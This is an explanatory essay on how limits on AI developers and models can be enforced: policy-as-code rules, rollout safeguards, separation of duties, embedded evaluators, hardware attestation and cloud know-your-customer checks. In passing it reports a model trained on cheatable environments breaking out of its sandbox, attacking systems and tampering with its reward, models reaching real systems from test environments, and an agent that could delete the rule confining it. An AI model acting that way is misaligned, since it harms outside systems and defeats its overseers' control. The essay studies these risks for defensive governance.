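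To see how much damage such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to that degree. Because the experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, it does not show what a few undetected ones would do in an ordinary training run. Anthropic suspects, but has not shown, that undetected flawed environments contributed to the July incidents.

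### One mistake on every cluster

A wrong command usually damages one system, but a wrong line in a shared definition reaches every system that software builds from it. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how this happened on 11 December 2024.

OpenAI ran hundreds of Kubernetes clusters and wanted to monitor their control planes better. Its engineers tested a new monitoring service on a staging cluster and saw no problems. The next day they merged the change at 2:23 pm, and the deployment pipeline applied it to all clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 pm.

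The new configuration made every node send requests to the API server, and each request took more work to handle as the cluster grew. If that work is proportional to the number of nodes, the total load is proportional to the square of that number. A cluster of 5,000 nodes would then put 2,500 times as much load on its API servers as one of 100 nodes. A test on a small cluster could therefore look fine while the largest clusters failed.

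DNS and caching also made the mistake worse. Services in a cluster find one another through DNS, which depended on the overloaded control plane. Each node kept recent addresses in a cache, so services failed gradually over the next 20 minutes, while the rollout continued. The first alerts came at 3:13 pm and customers noticed problems at 3:16 pm. Engineers identified the cause almost at once, but to remove the service they needed the API servers that it had overloaded. They shrank clusters, blocked some traffic and added server capacity until they could reach those servers. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 pm, more than four hours after the outage began.

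The automation quickly delivered one change to every cluster, as its designers intended. A rule for training jobs that a company distributes from one repository carries the same risk. If the rule is too strict by mistake, it could stop legitimate jobs everywhere. An overloaded policy engine that fails open would stop enforcing the rule everywhere, without an error message.

### How often people make mistakes

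Researchers have systematically counted errors in infrastructure code since at least 2019, when Rahman, Parnin and Williams identified recurring "security smells" in scripts for the configuration tool Puppet. A smell is a pattern that often signals a weakness, such as a password written into the file. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) lists later studies that found similar patterns in Ansible, Chef and Kubernetes, and one that found widespread violations of security policies in Terraform files.

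For *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 228 public repositories with at least five access rules each. They ran each language's official validator, which detects errors such as bad syntax and references to nonexistent attributes. The languages included OpenFGA, which derives permissions from relationships such as ownership.

| Language | Rules or files checked | Failed the validator | Share |
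|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 3,890 | 2,167 | 55.7% |
| Rego | 15,131 | 7,967 | 52.7% |
| OpenFGA | 360 | 146 | 40.6% |

These shares probably overstate how many rules are broken in use. One repository, a monitoring project with 75,000 stars on GitHub, failed only because it lacked a small configuration file that the validator required, and its rules passed once the researchers added the file. Open Policy Agent also changed Rego's syntax in version 1.0, so a file that worked for years can fail a current validator. The counts can also miss serious mistakes, since a valid rule may still give access to the wrong people.

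Mostofa and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which Microsoft researchers wanted to share one dataset through a download link. The link's access token gave full control over an internal storage account and exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data.

### Infrastructure code written by AI

Engineers increasingly let AI models write these files. The first benchmark for this, IaC-Eval (2024), asked models to write Terraform for 458 infrastructure descriptions. A model passed a task if its file was valid and Open Policy Agent rules confirmed that it described the requested infrastructure. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4 passed 19.4% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 86.6% on a benchmark of ordinary Python programming. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that only 59% of IaC-Eval's own reference solutions got through `terraform plan`, so flaws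 in the benchmark may partly explain the low score.

Later benchmarks have defined "pass" in different ways. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025), a file passed only if a cloud provider could build the infrastructure from it. The best models had pass rates slightly over 50% at the easiest of five levels, and the average at the hardest was 12.8%. This is the most demanding test of whether a file works, but a file that creates a public storage bucket would still pass.

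Tarasova and colleagues tested changes to existing projects, which is closer to everyday work. Their 100 tasks used AWS's Cloud Development Kit, which lets engineers write an ordinary program that generates a declaration. A model passed a task if the generated declaration met all the unit tests, and the researchers did not deploy anything. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 34% of the tasks at the first attempt and 64% at the second, after seeing the error messages and test results. The researchers caution that these messages sometimes contained the expected values, which a model could copy. The paper appeared in June 2026, but its models date from early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

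More recent models still leave many tasks unfinished. *InfraDev* (2026) tested six coding agents on AI infrastructure software, such as programs for training and reinforcement learning. This is ordinary code rather than declarations, but a fault in it could affect the same clusters. GPT-6 Sol, the best of the six, passed 78.8% of the tests but completed only 38.9% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed almost the same share of tests, 78.6%, but completed 30.6% of the tasks. The difference came from a few precise tests. A reviewer who sees most of the tests pass could therefore easily approve an incomplete change.

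The choice of coding tool is also a poor guide to quality unless the model is specified. *InfraBench* (2026) found that results with the same tool varied by more than 25 percentage points depending on the model. A company that approves an AI tool for infrastructure changes should approve it with a fixed model version and test again when the vendor changes the model.

Vargas and colleagues asked whether the generated files were also secure. Seven models wrote Terraform for 17 setups on Amazon's cloud, five times for each of six prompts. Trivy then scanned the valid files for vulnerabilities of at least medium severity, and Checkov scanned them for any departure from its list of security and operating policies. The two scanner columns below show the results when the prompt named the exact checks that the file had to satisfy.

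| Model | Valid Terraform | Valid files that `terraform plan` accepted | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0.8% | 0% |

When the prompt did not mention security, none of these four models produced any file that passed Checkov. They evidently did not add protections without being asked. WizardCoder, a small open model, wrote valid files almost as often as the large models but almost never wrote secure ones, so a file's validity does not indicate whether it is secure.

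The Checkov column makes the files look worse than they are, because a file fails if it fails a single check. Two of the most frequent failures were missing notifications for storage events and missing copies of the data in a second region. Such copies are a sensible precaution against losing data, but a test environment can do without them.

When the researchers showed the models the scanner results for their first versions and asked for a second, Claude Opus 4's pass rate on Checkov rose from 8.5% over all its prompts to 20.8%, and GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%. Feedback is worth giving, but most of the new versions still failed Checkov.

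### Rules written by AI

A mistake in a generated rule is harder to notice than a mistake in a server definition, because the rule may never come up against the case that it gets wrong. Suppose the company asks a model to write the rule "researchers may stop their own jobs" in Rego and receives this:

```
allow if {
  input.action == "stop"
  input.user.role == "researcher"
}
```

The rule compiles, lets researchers stop their own jobs, and keeps guests from stopping any. But it also lets any researcher stop `pretrain-0417`, because it is missing the line `input.job.owner == input.user.name`. A test with a guest would pass, so the mistake would show up only in a test with a researcher who doesn't own the job.

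*Prose2Policy (P2P)*, by two engineers at Apple (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), measures how often models make such mistakes. Its pipeline turns English sentences about access into Rego in several steps. The pipeline accepted 389 of 485 sentences, and 95.3% of the resulting rules compiled. Of the rules that compiled, 82.2% allowed a request they should allow and 98.9% refused one they should refuse. However, the pipeline wrote the rules and the tests from the same interpretation of each sentence, so if that interpretation was wrong, the test would repeat the error and the rule would pass.

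Six months later, their stricter evaluation gave much lower figures. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) counted a rule as correct only if it compiled, met a style checker's standards and passed both kinds of test. If the model generated no rule for a sentence, they counted that as a failure. With a single prompt, a Claude model produced correct rules for 15.3% of 372 sentences. An improved pipeline reached 50.3%.

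Most of the failures were missing rules. The single prompt produced code for only 77 sentences, of which 74% were correct, and the pipeline rejected 166 sentences as unclear. A missing permission is safe in an engine that denies requests by default, but a missing prohibition is unsafe in Kubernetes admission.

The finished rules contained fewer errors, but more worrying ones. With the single prompt, five of eight prohibitions lacked an active `deny` rule. They only set the default answer to "no", so a permission added later would override them. Three of five rules about people's own records omitted the ownership condition. The improved pipeline got seven of the eight prohibitions and all five ownership rules right. These numbers are very small. The pipeline also includes a special check for phrases such as "their own", so it may do less well with conditions its designers did not foresee.

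Mostofa and colleagues had models write whole policies from an application's code, comments and documentation. After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid. To check the policies' decisions, the researchers had different models write test requests from the same material. OpenFGA policies gave the expected answer in 98% to 99.6% of tests, Cedar policies in 82% to 86.5% and Rego policies in 76% to 80%. The gap is probably because many Cedar and Rego decisions depended on six or more conditions, while most OpenFGA decisions depended on at most one.

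Some of the disagreements between policies and tests came from errors in the tests. Two people reviewed 390 of the test cases and judged between 91.5% and 96.9% of them correct, depending on the language. But the procedure could also hide mistakes in the policies, because whenever a policy and a test disagreed, a model reconsidered the test first.

A generated rule can widen access and still pass every test. In the study's photo-sharing application, the original rule let one named user view a public album. The generated rule let any logged-in user view it, and all 16 test requests agreed with the rule. The researchers regard this as an improvement, and for a public album it may be. But if the resource were model weights and the original rule named one engineer, the same generalisation would give everyone with an account access to the weights.

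### What the safeguards catch

**Tests for rules.** Open Policy Agent can run tests along with the rules, so a build pipeline can reject a change that breaks one. The Rego rule that requires every image to have a digest checked only a job's main containers. This test would have exposed the gap:

```
test_init_image_without_digest if {
  job := {"request": {"object": {"spec": {"template": {"spec": {
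    "containers": [],
    "initContainers": [{"name": "setup", "image": "setup:latest"}]
  }}}}}}
  count(deny) > 0 with input as job
}
```

The test submits a job whose "init" container has no digest, and passes only if the rule raises at least one objection. The original rule raises none, so the test fails. An author who forgot about init containers when writing the rule would probably not write this test either. A coverage report would not help, because it shows which lines of the rule the tests ran, and the line for init containers is missing. It is therefore better if somebody else writes the tests from the written requirement, without looking at the rule. Tests are worth writing because they take little effort and stop old mistakes from returning.

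**Staged rollout.** After its December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised to introduce infrastructure changes in phases and to monitor the clusters' control planes as well as the services on them. The first phase has to be chosen with care, because the fault behind the outage appeared only in large clusters and took up to 20 minutes to show. A first phase of a few small clusters followed by a ten-minute wait would have missed it. OpenAI also planned to release bad changes on purpose to test whether its systems would detect and undo them.

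Staged rollout works best for catching mistakes that break something. A rule that admits too many jobs causes no alerts in any phase. Staging also weakens a new limit on compute, since while it applies to only a tenth of the clusters, a researcher can submit the job to one of the others.

**Independent layers.** If two safeguards each miss 5% of dangerous cases and fail independently, both miss only 0.25%. In general, the chance that both miss is

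P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did).

Two safeguards that each miss 5% of cases would together miss 0.25% if their failures were independent. If the second instead misses 60% of the cases that get past the first, together they miss 3%, twelve times as many. Anthropic's safeguards in July were closer to the second case, because the prompt's wording and the light monitoring both relied on the belief that the environment was offline. OpenAI's outage involved a similar dependence, because the repair needed the system that had failed. OpenAI therefore planned an emergency route to its API servers.

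Since July, Anthropic has used a classifier to monitor what the model does during internal evaluations. If the model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It can work even when the configuration files and the prompt are both wrong, so it is more independent than a second configuration file would be. Anthropic has not said how many attempts the classifier misses.

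**Live probes.** Admission rules can have an equivalent of the sandbox script. Once an hour, a program could submit a job that breaks a rule, such as one whose image has no digest, and raise an alarm if the cluster accepts it. Kubernetes can run a request through all its admission checks without storing it, so the test job would never start. Unlike a test in the build pipeline, the probe would detect a deleted rule or a policy engine that was down and letting requests through. It would have to run in every namespace, because a probe in one can't detect an exemption in another. Outsiders care whether the cluster refuses the job, and live probes come closest of these safeguards to testing that.

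**Automated review.** Anthropic reports that software reviews its infrastructure code changes before engineers merge them, but it has published no figures on how many mistakes this finds. According to *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), policy engines are bad at judging, for example, whether a directory is safe to delete because other usable backups exist. The paper proposes that separate reviewers assess the context of such a change and sign their verdicts, while fixed rules remain the first line of defence.

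Review by models could also help people who see too many warnings to take each one seriously, but the reviewing model may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the change. Reviews of proposed changes also cover only what passes through the company's own repositories. The open connection behind the July incidents was in a partner's environment, so a review of Anthropic's own code would probably not have found it.

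## Can a developer be bound by rules it can rewrite?

Even a correctly written rule binds a party only if that party cannot change the rule, cannot change or switch off the policy engine, and cannot run the work on a system that the engine does not check. For example, a researcher who cannot edit the rule for training jobs can still avoid it if she can start the same job on a cluster without the rule.

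### One rule and four parties

Take the example company's rule that every training job needs a registered run number.

| Party | Change the rule? | Switch off the engine? | Run the job elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | No, if she cannot edit the rules or approve her own edits | No | Only in an exempt namespace or on machines she obtains herself |
| AI agent | No, unless it finds a credential or a reviewer approves its edit | No, unless it finds a credential | Yes, if its environment has a way out |
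| Platform administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company leadership | Yes, by deciding to | Yes, by giving an instruction | Yes, by renting or building another cluster |

The last column is the weak point for the researcher. An exempt namespace would work, but renting the machines privately is hardly realistic, since `pretrain-0417` would cost her about $1.4 million at two dollars per GPU-hour.

An AI agent with a narrow identity has no more permissions than she has, but it may try more routes than a person would. In the July 2026 incidents, models at both Anthropic and OpenAI reached real systems from test environments. The weak point with agents is therefore also work that the policy engine can't control. The remedy is to isolate the agent's environment and test that isolation.

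The rule fails for the administrator at the first question. One command is enough to delete the binding that makes the policy apply:

```
kubectl delete validatingadmissionpolicybinding \
  training-cluster.example.com
```

The company's leaders don't need the command, because they decide what the rule should be. They could have the register accept any number, or declare that a certain run is not training.

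### Who may change what

A company can improve the administrator's row through separation of duties, dividing a dangerous task so that no single person can complete it. The duties to divide here are approving rule changes, administering the cluster, managing accounts and storing the logs. Companies can easily overlook account management, but whoever manages the groups can add herself to the one that approves rule changes.

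In a company that follows GitOps, a software agent copies approved rules from Git to the cluster. In normal operation, only the agent's account should be able to edit the rules on the cluster, and an edit by anyone else should raise an alarm. The Git repository is therefore as sensitive as the cluster, because anyone who can merge a change into the repository without review can use the agent's permissions.

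No workload should be able to edit the rule that confines it. A job acts in the cluster through a service account, an identity for programs. If that account can edit policies, any code in the container, such as a compromised library or an AI agent that treats the rule as an obstacle to its task, can delete the rule and then submit the job it would have blocked. Researchers can also gain this access indirectly, because anyone who can create pods in a Kubernetes namespace can normally run them under any service account there. If the GitOps agent ran in `language-models`, the researcher could start a pod under its identity and edit the rules. The GitOps agent and the policy engine therefore need to run in a namespace where no researcher or job can start anything.

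Separating duties helps a great deal against stolen accounts. Suppose that ten people can each change the rule alone, and that an attacker has a 2% chance per year of taking over any given account. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If every change instead needs one person from each of two groups of five, the attacker has to succeed in both groups:

(1 − 0.98⁵)² ≈ 0.9%.

The calculation assumes that the two groups fail independently, which is reasonable for stolen passwords but not for instructions from management. If both groups report to the same executive, she can ask both to agree and replace anyone who refuses.

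Separation still makes it harder for leaders to act in secret, because more employees have to know about the change and one of them may object. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, relies partly on this. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. For the most advanced systems, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO", but Anthropic's own plan at that level is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

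### A company that revised its own limits

The best-documented case of a developer loosening its own limits involves a written policy, not code. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safety work fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

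Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that the policy's thresholds had proved ambiguous, so approaching one did not give other companies or governments a clear reason to act. It also says politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

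Critics mostly object to the broken promise. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, and that he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the abandoned commitments include a promise not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and was not at Anthropic when the company made them.

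The change was narrower than some headlines suggested. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The new policy also keeps some promises to delay development. If Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until it no longer believes it has that lead. It will also delay if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition applies.

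Its argument about competitors may well be right, but it is also the reason such a promise cannot bind a company for long. A pause hurts a company most when rivals are close, which is also when the company has the strongest reasons to revise the promise. Smaller revisions, each with a defensible reason, had followed the same pattern. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company once finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy allowed six months, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, the same month it put the standard into effect.

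The procedure for changing the policy is at least explicit. The CEO and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the Board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. If the pause commitment had been an admission rule, the same decision would still have removed it, through a reviewed change in Git that left a more precise record.

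The removed commitment could soon have mattered. One of the policy's thresholds is the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on the overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. Anthropic's documentation for its newest released model, dated one day earlier, says the company does not believe that model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

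Less than nine months passed between the end of the promise to pause and the first announcement that the company had met this threshold. Whether the old policy would have forced a pause depends on which safeguards Anthropic had ready by then. The episode also shows that a rule in code still depends on human judgment. A policy engine can refuse training jobs whenever a setting reads "threshold met", but a person has to enter that value, and here the company and its reviewer could reasonably disagree about when the threshold was met.

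### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who learn of a changed limit only from the company's announcement can do little about it. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model shortly before release, and those tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

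Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from the agreements.

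| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
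| What employees say | Not specified | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI says the terms fulfill the White House accord, which requires less than Altman's pledge. OpenAI's control over the material for each assessment supports Mowshowitz's argument. For METR's first assessment, OpenAI selected its largest reinforcement learning run, within which METR sets its own priorities.

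Redactions can remove much of what the public gains from an outside assessment. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, and that this assessment began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluators. The concern about helping other developers go faster is serious, but it applies to almost any detailed evidence about how a developer makes progress.

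Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. Developers choose them, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work of Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against other significant commercial ties like this. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

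The published terms let evaluators look and report, but give them no say in which jobs run or who may edit a rule. The company can still rewrite a rule while evaluators are on site, but the evaluators can help others find out sooner, especially if they can read the rules repository, the cluster's audit log and the cloud bills without asking for each file. This also benefits a company that means to act openly, because others can check what it says.

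### Approvals and logs that outsiders hold

A stronger arrangement requires an outsider's agreement before a rule changes. This is technically simple, since the cluster can accept a new version of a rule only if both the company and the outsider have digitally signed it. With only one outsider, a lost key or a closed office could prevent an urgent correction, so the company could appoint two and accept either signature alongside its own. Neither the company nor the outsiders could then change a rule alone.

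The check runs on the company's machines, though, so an administrator with access to the API server's disk can replace the program that verifies the signatures. The outsider's key therefore protects the rule only as well as the company protects that program. The key is more effective if the work cannot proceed without it, as when a hospital keeps the key to its encrypted dataset.

A developer could give an outsider similar power over its own model by encrypting every checkpoint with a key the outsider controls. It would have to do this from the first training step, because it could use any unencrypted copy without the outsider's permission. A failure on the outsider's side could then halt training. The developer could also still train another model without this arrangement.

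Public logs require less of the company. Anthropic already publishes old versions of its policy with the changes marked, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals it has completed or changed. One goal, on finding ways around its own safeguards, was due in January 2027 and left the active list in October 2026, after the company reported completing it. This is useful, but Anthropic runs the page and could edit it.

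A transparency log removes most of that freedom. It is an append-only list with a top hash, computed over all the entries, that changes if anybody alters or removes an old one. The top hash is the root of a tree of hashes, so proving that an entry belongs to a log of n entries takes only about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries. Independent witnesses compare copies of the top hash, because an operator could otherwise show different logs to different people. If a company had to enter each rule change a month before it took effect, outsiders would have time to object. But the log only contains what the company says its rules are, and a cluster can run different ones.

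### Attesting to a rule

Remote attestation can help outsiders check whether a machine is running under the published rule. The machine's processor signs a statement of what software the machine started with, using a key the manufacturer built into the chip, and an outsider checks the signature. The open-source projects Kata Containers and Confidential Containers apply this to Kubernetes.

An ordinary container shares its node's operating system kernel, so the node's administrator can read its memory or open a command line inside it. Kata Containers starts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Confidential Containers also uses a processor feature, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, to encrypt the virtual machine's memory and keep the node's administrator out.

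The node must still be able to ask for things, such as starting a container or running a command. A small program inside the virtual machine, the Kata agent, receives these requests and can check each against a policy in Rego. Simplified, the policy for `pretrain-0417` might be:

```
default CreateContainerRequest := false
default ExecProcessRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
  input.image == "registry.example/trainer@sha256:9f2c..."
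}
```

Only the trainer image can start, and nobody, including cluster administrators, can open a command line. Unlike Kubernetes admission rules, which protect the cluster from its users, these rules protect the job from the people who run the cluster.

The administrator does supply the policy's text when the virtual machine starts, which seems to give the game away. The hash of that text solves the problem, in these steps:

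1. The node starts the virtual machine and gives the processor a hash of the configuration that contains the policy. The processor fixes this value for the life of the machine.
2. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the text it received and refuses to continue if the two differ.
3. An outside verifier sends a random number, which stops anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The processor signs a report with the random number, the hash of the configuration and measurements of the software that the virtual machine started with.
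5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with those it expects. If they match, a key broker releases a secret, such as the key to the hospital's data.

An administrator can start the machine with a looser policy, but the policy's hash will then differ, so the broker will withhold the key. The developer can still rewrite the rule, but the key holder will notice. This works only if the verifier has the correct hash to compare against, because a report on a policy that allows everything would also be genuine.

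A training job also needs its GPUs inside the boundary. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the H100 and produce their own signed reports. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* reports that in March 2026 Nvidia announced GPU support for Kata Containers, which it had developed with the Confidential Containers community. This lets companies protect training and inference with their existing Kubernetes tools. The announcement does not show that anyone has trained a large model this way. For `pretrain-0417`, a verifier would have to check 128 virtual machines and 1,024 GPUs, and the job would also need to protect data passing between nodes.

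Even complete reports would show only that these machines started with certain software under a certain policy, not what the trainer learned or whether the program has a flaw that lets somebody in later. Like replays and audit logs, they also leave out undeclared machines, so a company could run one attested cluster for its auditors and an undeclared, ordinary one alongside it.

Outsiders also have to trust several parties. The chip maker could sign a false report or lose control of its signing key. The verifier could accept any report, so it must not belong to the developer. Someone also has to guard the building against physical attacks on the servers. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys that sign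 attestation reports. An attacker could use those keys to forge reports.

Physical attacks matter more when the aim is to bind a developer that owns its data centre than when a bank rents protected machines. The bank mainly worries about the cloud provider's staff, who would risk their jobs and the provider's reputation by opening a server. The developer has physical access to its own servers and can take as long as it wants to attack them. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, under which hardware need not withstand every attack but must show that somebody has tampered with it, as in nuclear inspections. That seems right, but it requires giving inspectors access to the data centre.

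### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a similar design at scale in Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. The servers use Apple's own chips and run only software Apple has signed. They have no remote command line, and Apple designed them to keep no user data after answering. Apple publishes the software of every production build for inspection and records its measurements in a transparency log. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request only to machines whose software appears in the log.

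Apple writes the software, so it can change these rules whenever it likes. But it cannot secretly run an unpublished version on users' requests, because their phones would not send requests to it. It also cannot move the work to ordinary servers, which lack the keys to read the requests. A developer that attests only some of its clusters could still move work to the others, but here the user's device prevents that.

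The arrangement still requires trust in Apple, which makes the chips, the servers and the phones that check them. It protects users' requests from the company but does not restrict which models Apple trains or how much computing power it uses. The phone can constrain Apple because it can withhold the request that Apple's servers need. A training run on the developer's own data, in its own building, needs nothing from the public. It depends instead on the suppliers of the chips and, if the developer rents, the machines.

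## Could cloud providers or chips enforce the limits from outside?

A cloud provider can take away the machines it rents to a developer. The example company's administrators can delete the admission rule on their own cluster, but they can't edit the cloud provider's software, which controls whether the 128 nodes run at all. A limit inside the chips would cover more, because it would also apply in the developer's own data centre. Cloud providers already keep most of the records they would need to limit rented machines, whereas limits inside chips exist mainly as designs.

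### The provider's control plane

Two control planes manage the researcher's GPUs. The company administers the Kubernetes control plane, which accepts `pretrain-0417` and places its pods. The cloud provider runs the other. When Terraform ordered the 128 nodes, the provider's control plane checked the account's credentials and quota, chose physical servers and started the machines. The company's administrators can do what they like inside those machines, but the provider controls the hardware underneath.

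A provider's rule would therefore hold even if the company's leaders wanted to remove it. But the provider's control plane receives orders for machines, not job files, so it has no run numbers, datasets or image digests to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) lists the information providers have instead, based on privacy policies and interviews with commercial providers.

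| Record | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Who rents the machines | Much of it |
| Type and number of machines, hours of use | The most computing power the customer can have used | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw, traffic between nodes | Which machines work together, and roughly on what | Partly, by changing the work, which probably slows it down |
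| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | The same in more detail, where the provider collects it | Partly, as above |
| Code, data and settings | What the customer is training | Providers normally do not look |

The network layout can suggest what a customer plans to do even before a job starts. A customer who orders tens of thousands of GPUs on one fast network probably intends to train a large model, since few other uses need so many chips to exchange data constantly.

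Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers' claims, and enforcing rules. They rate keeping records and closing accounts as highly feasible because providers already do both. In 2024, providers could not block a particular model without reading the customer's code or data. Limits enforced by providers would therefore apply mostly to accounts and machines.

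### Know your customer

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious ones, a duty known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes the same duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. The provider would convert the chip-hours on each customer's bill into FLOP and receive warnings when the total reached, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. At the threshold, it would have to check the customer's identity, and it would end access if the checks had not been done.

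Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a customer rents 10,000 H100s that run at 40% of their peak rate. The first warning would come after about 15 days and the second after 23, leaving six days to finish the checks. Egan and Heim expect such cases to be rare because most customers stay far below the threshold, and those who will exceed it usually negotiate their order with a sales team, so the provider knows from the start.

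The checks cover the company's registration, directors, purpose and ultimate owners. The provider would report only customers who match a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include being on the US Entity List of restricted organisations, unclear funding, or a request for much more computing power than leading models currently need. The last sign would also fit any leading developer planning a record training run. Egan and Heim add that the checks could stop an AI system from renting machines for itself, because it is not a legal entity, though it could still use the account of a company that had passed.

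The threshold triggers an identity check rather than a cap, so a customer who passes can continue to train. This makes it reasonable to count all the compute a customer uses. Egan and Heim note that development can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, so some customers would reach the threshold even though their final run was well below it. They would lose little by proving who they are, but reaching the threshold this way would be a bad reason to cut them off.

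Heim and colleagues would give providers more to do. Customers would declare what they use the machines for, and the provider would compare the declaration with its records. It could also refuse machines to a developer that had not told the government about a large run. As a rule in Rego, this might read:

```
deny contains msg if {
  customer := data.customers[input.account]
  customer.flop_used + input.flop_requested > 1e25
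  not customer.government_notified
  msg := "no proof that the government knows of this run"
}
```

As with other Rego rules, a missing entry does not trigger a refusal, so an account absent from the provider's register would pass. Accounts with the same owner would also have to count toward one total. A customer who rents by the hour gives no end date, so the provider would have to repeat the check as the hours add up.

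### What became of the American rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, put part of this into law. It asked three parties to report.

| Who reports | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a large cluster | Its existence and location | Above 10²⁰ operations per second, with a network faster than 100 Gbit/s |
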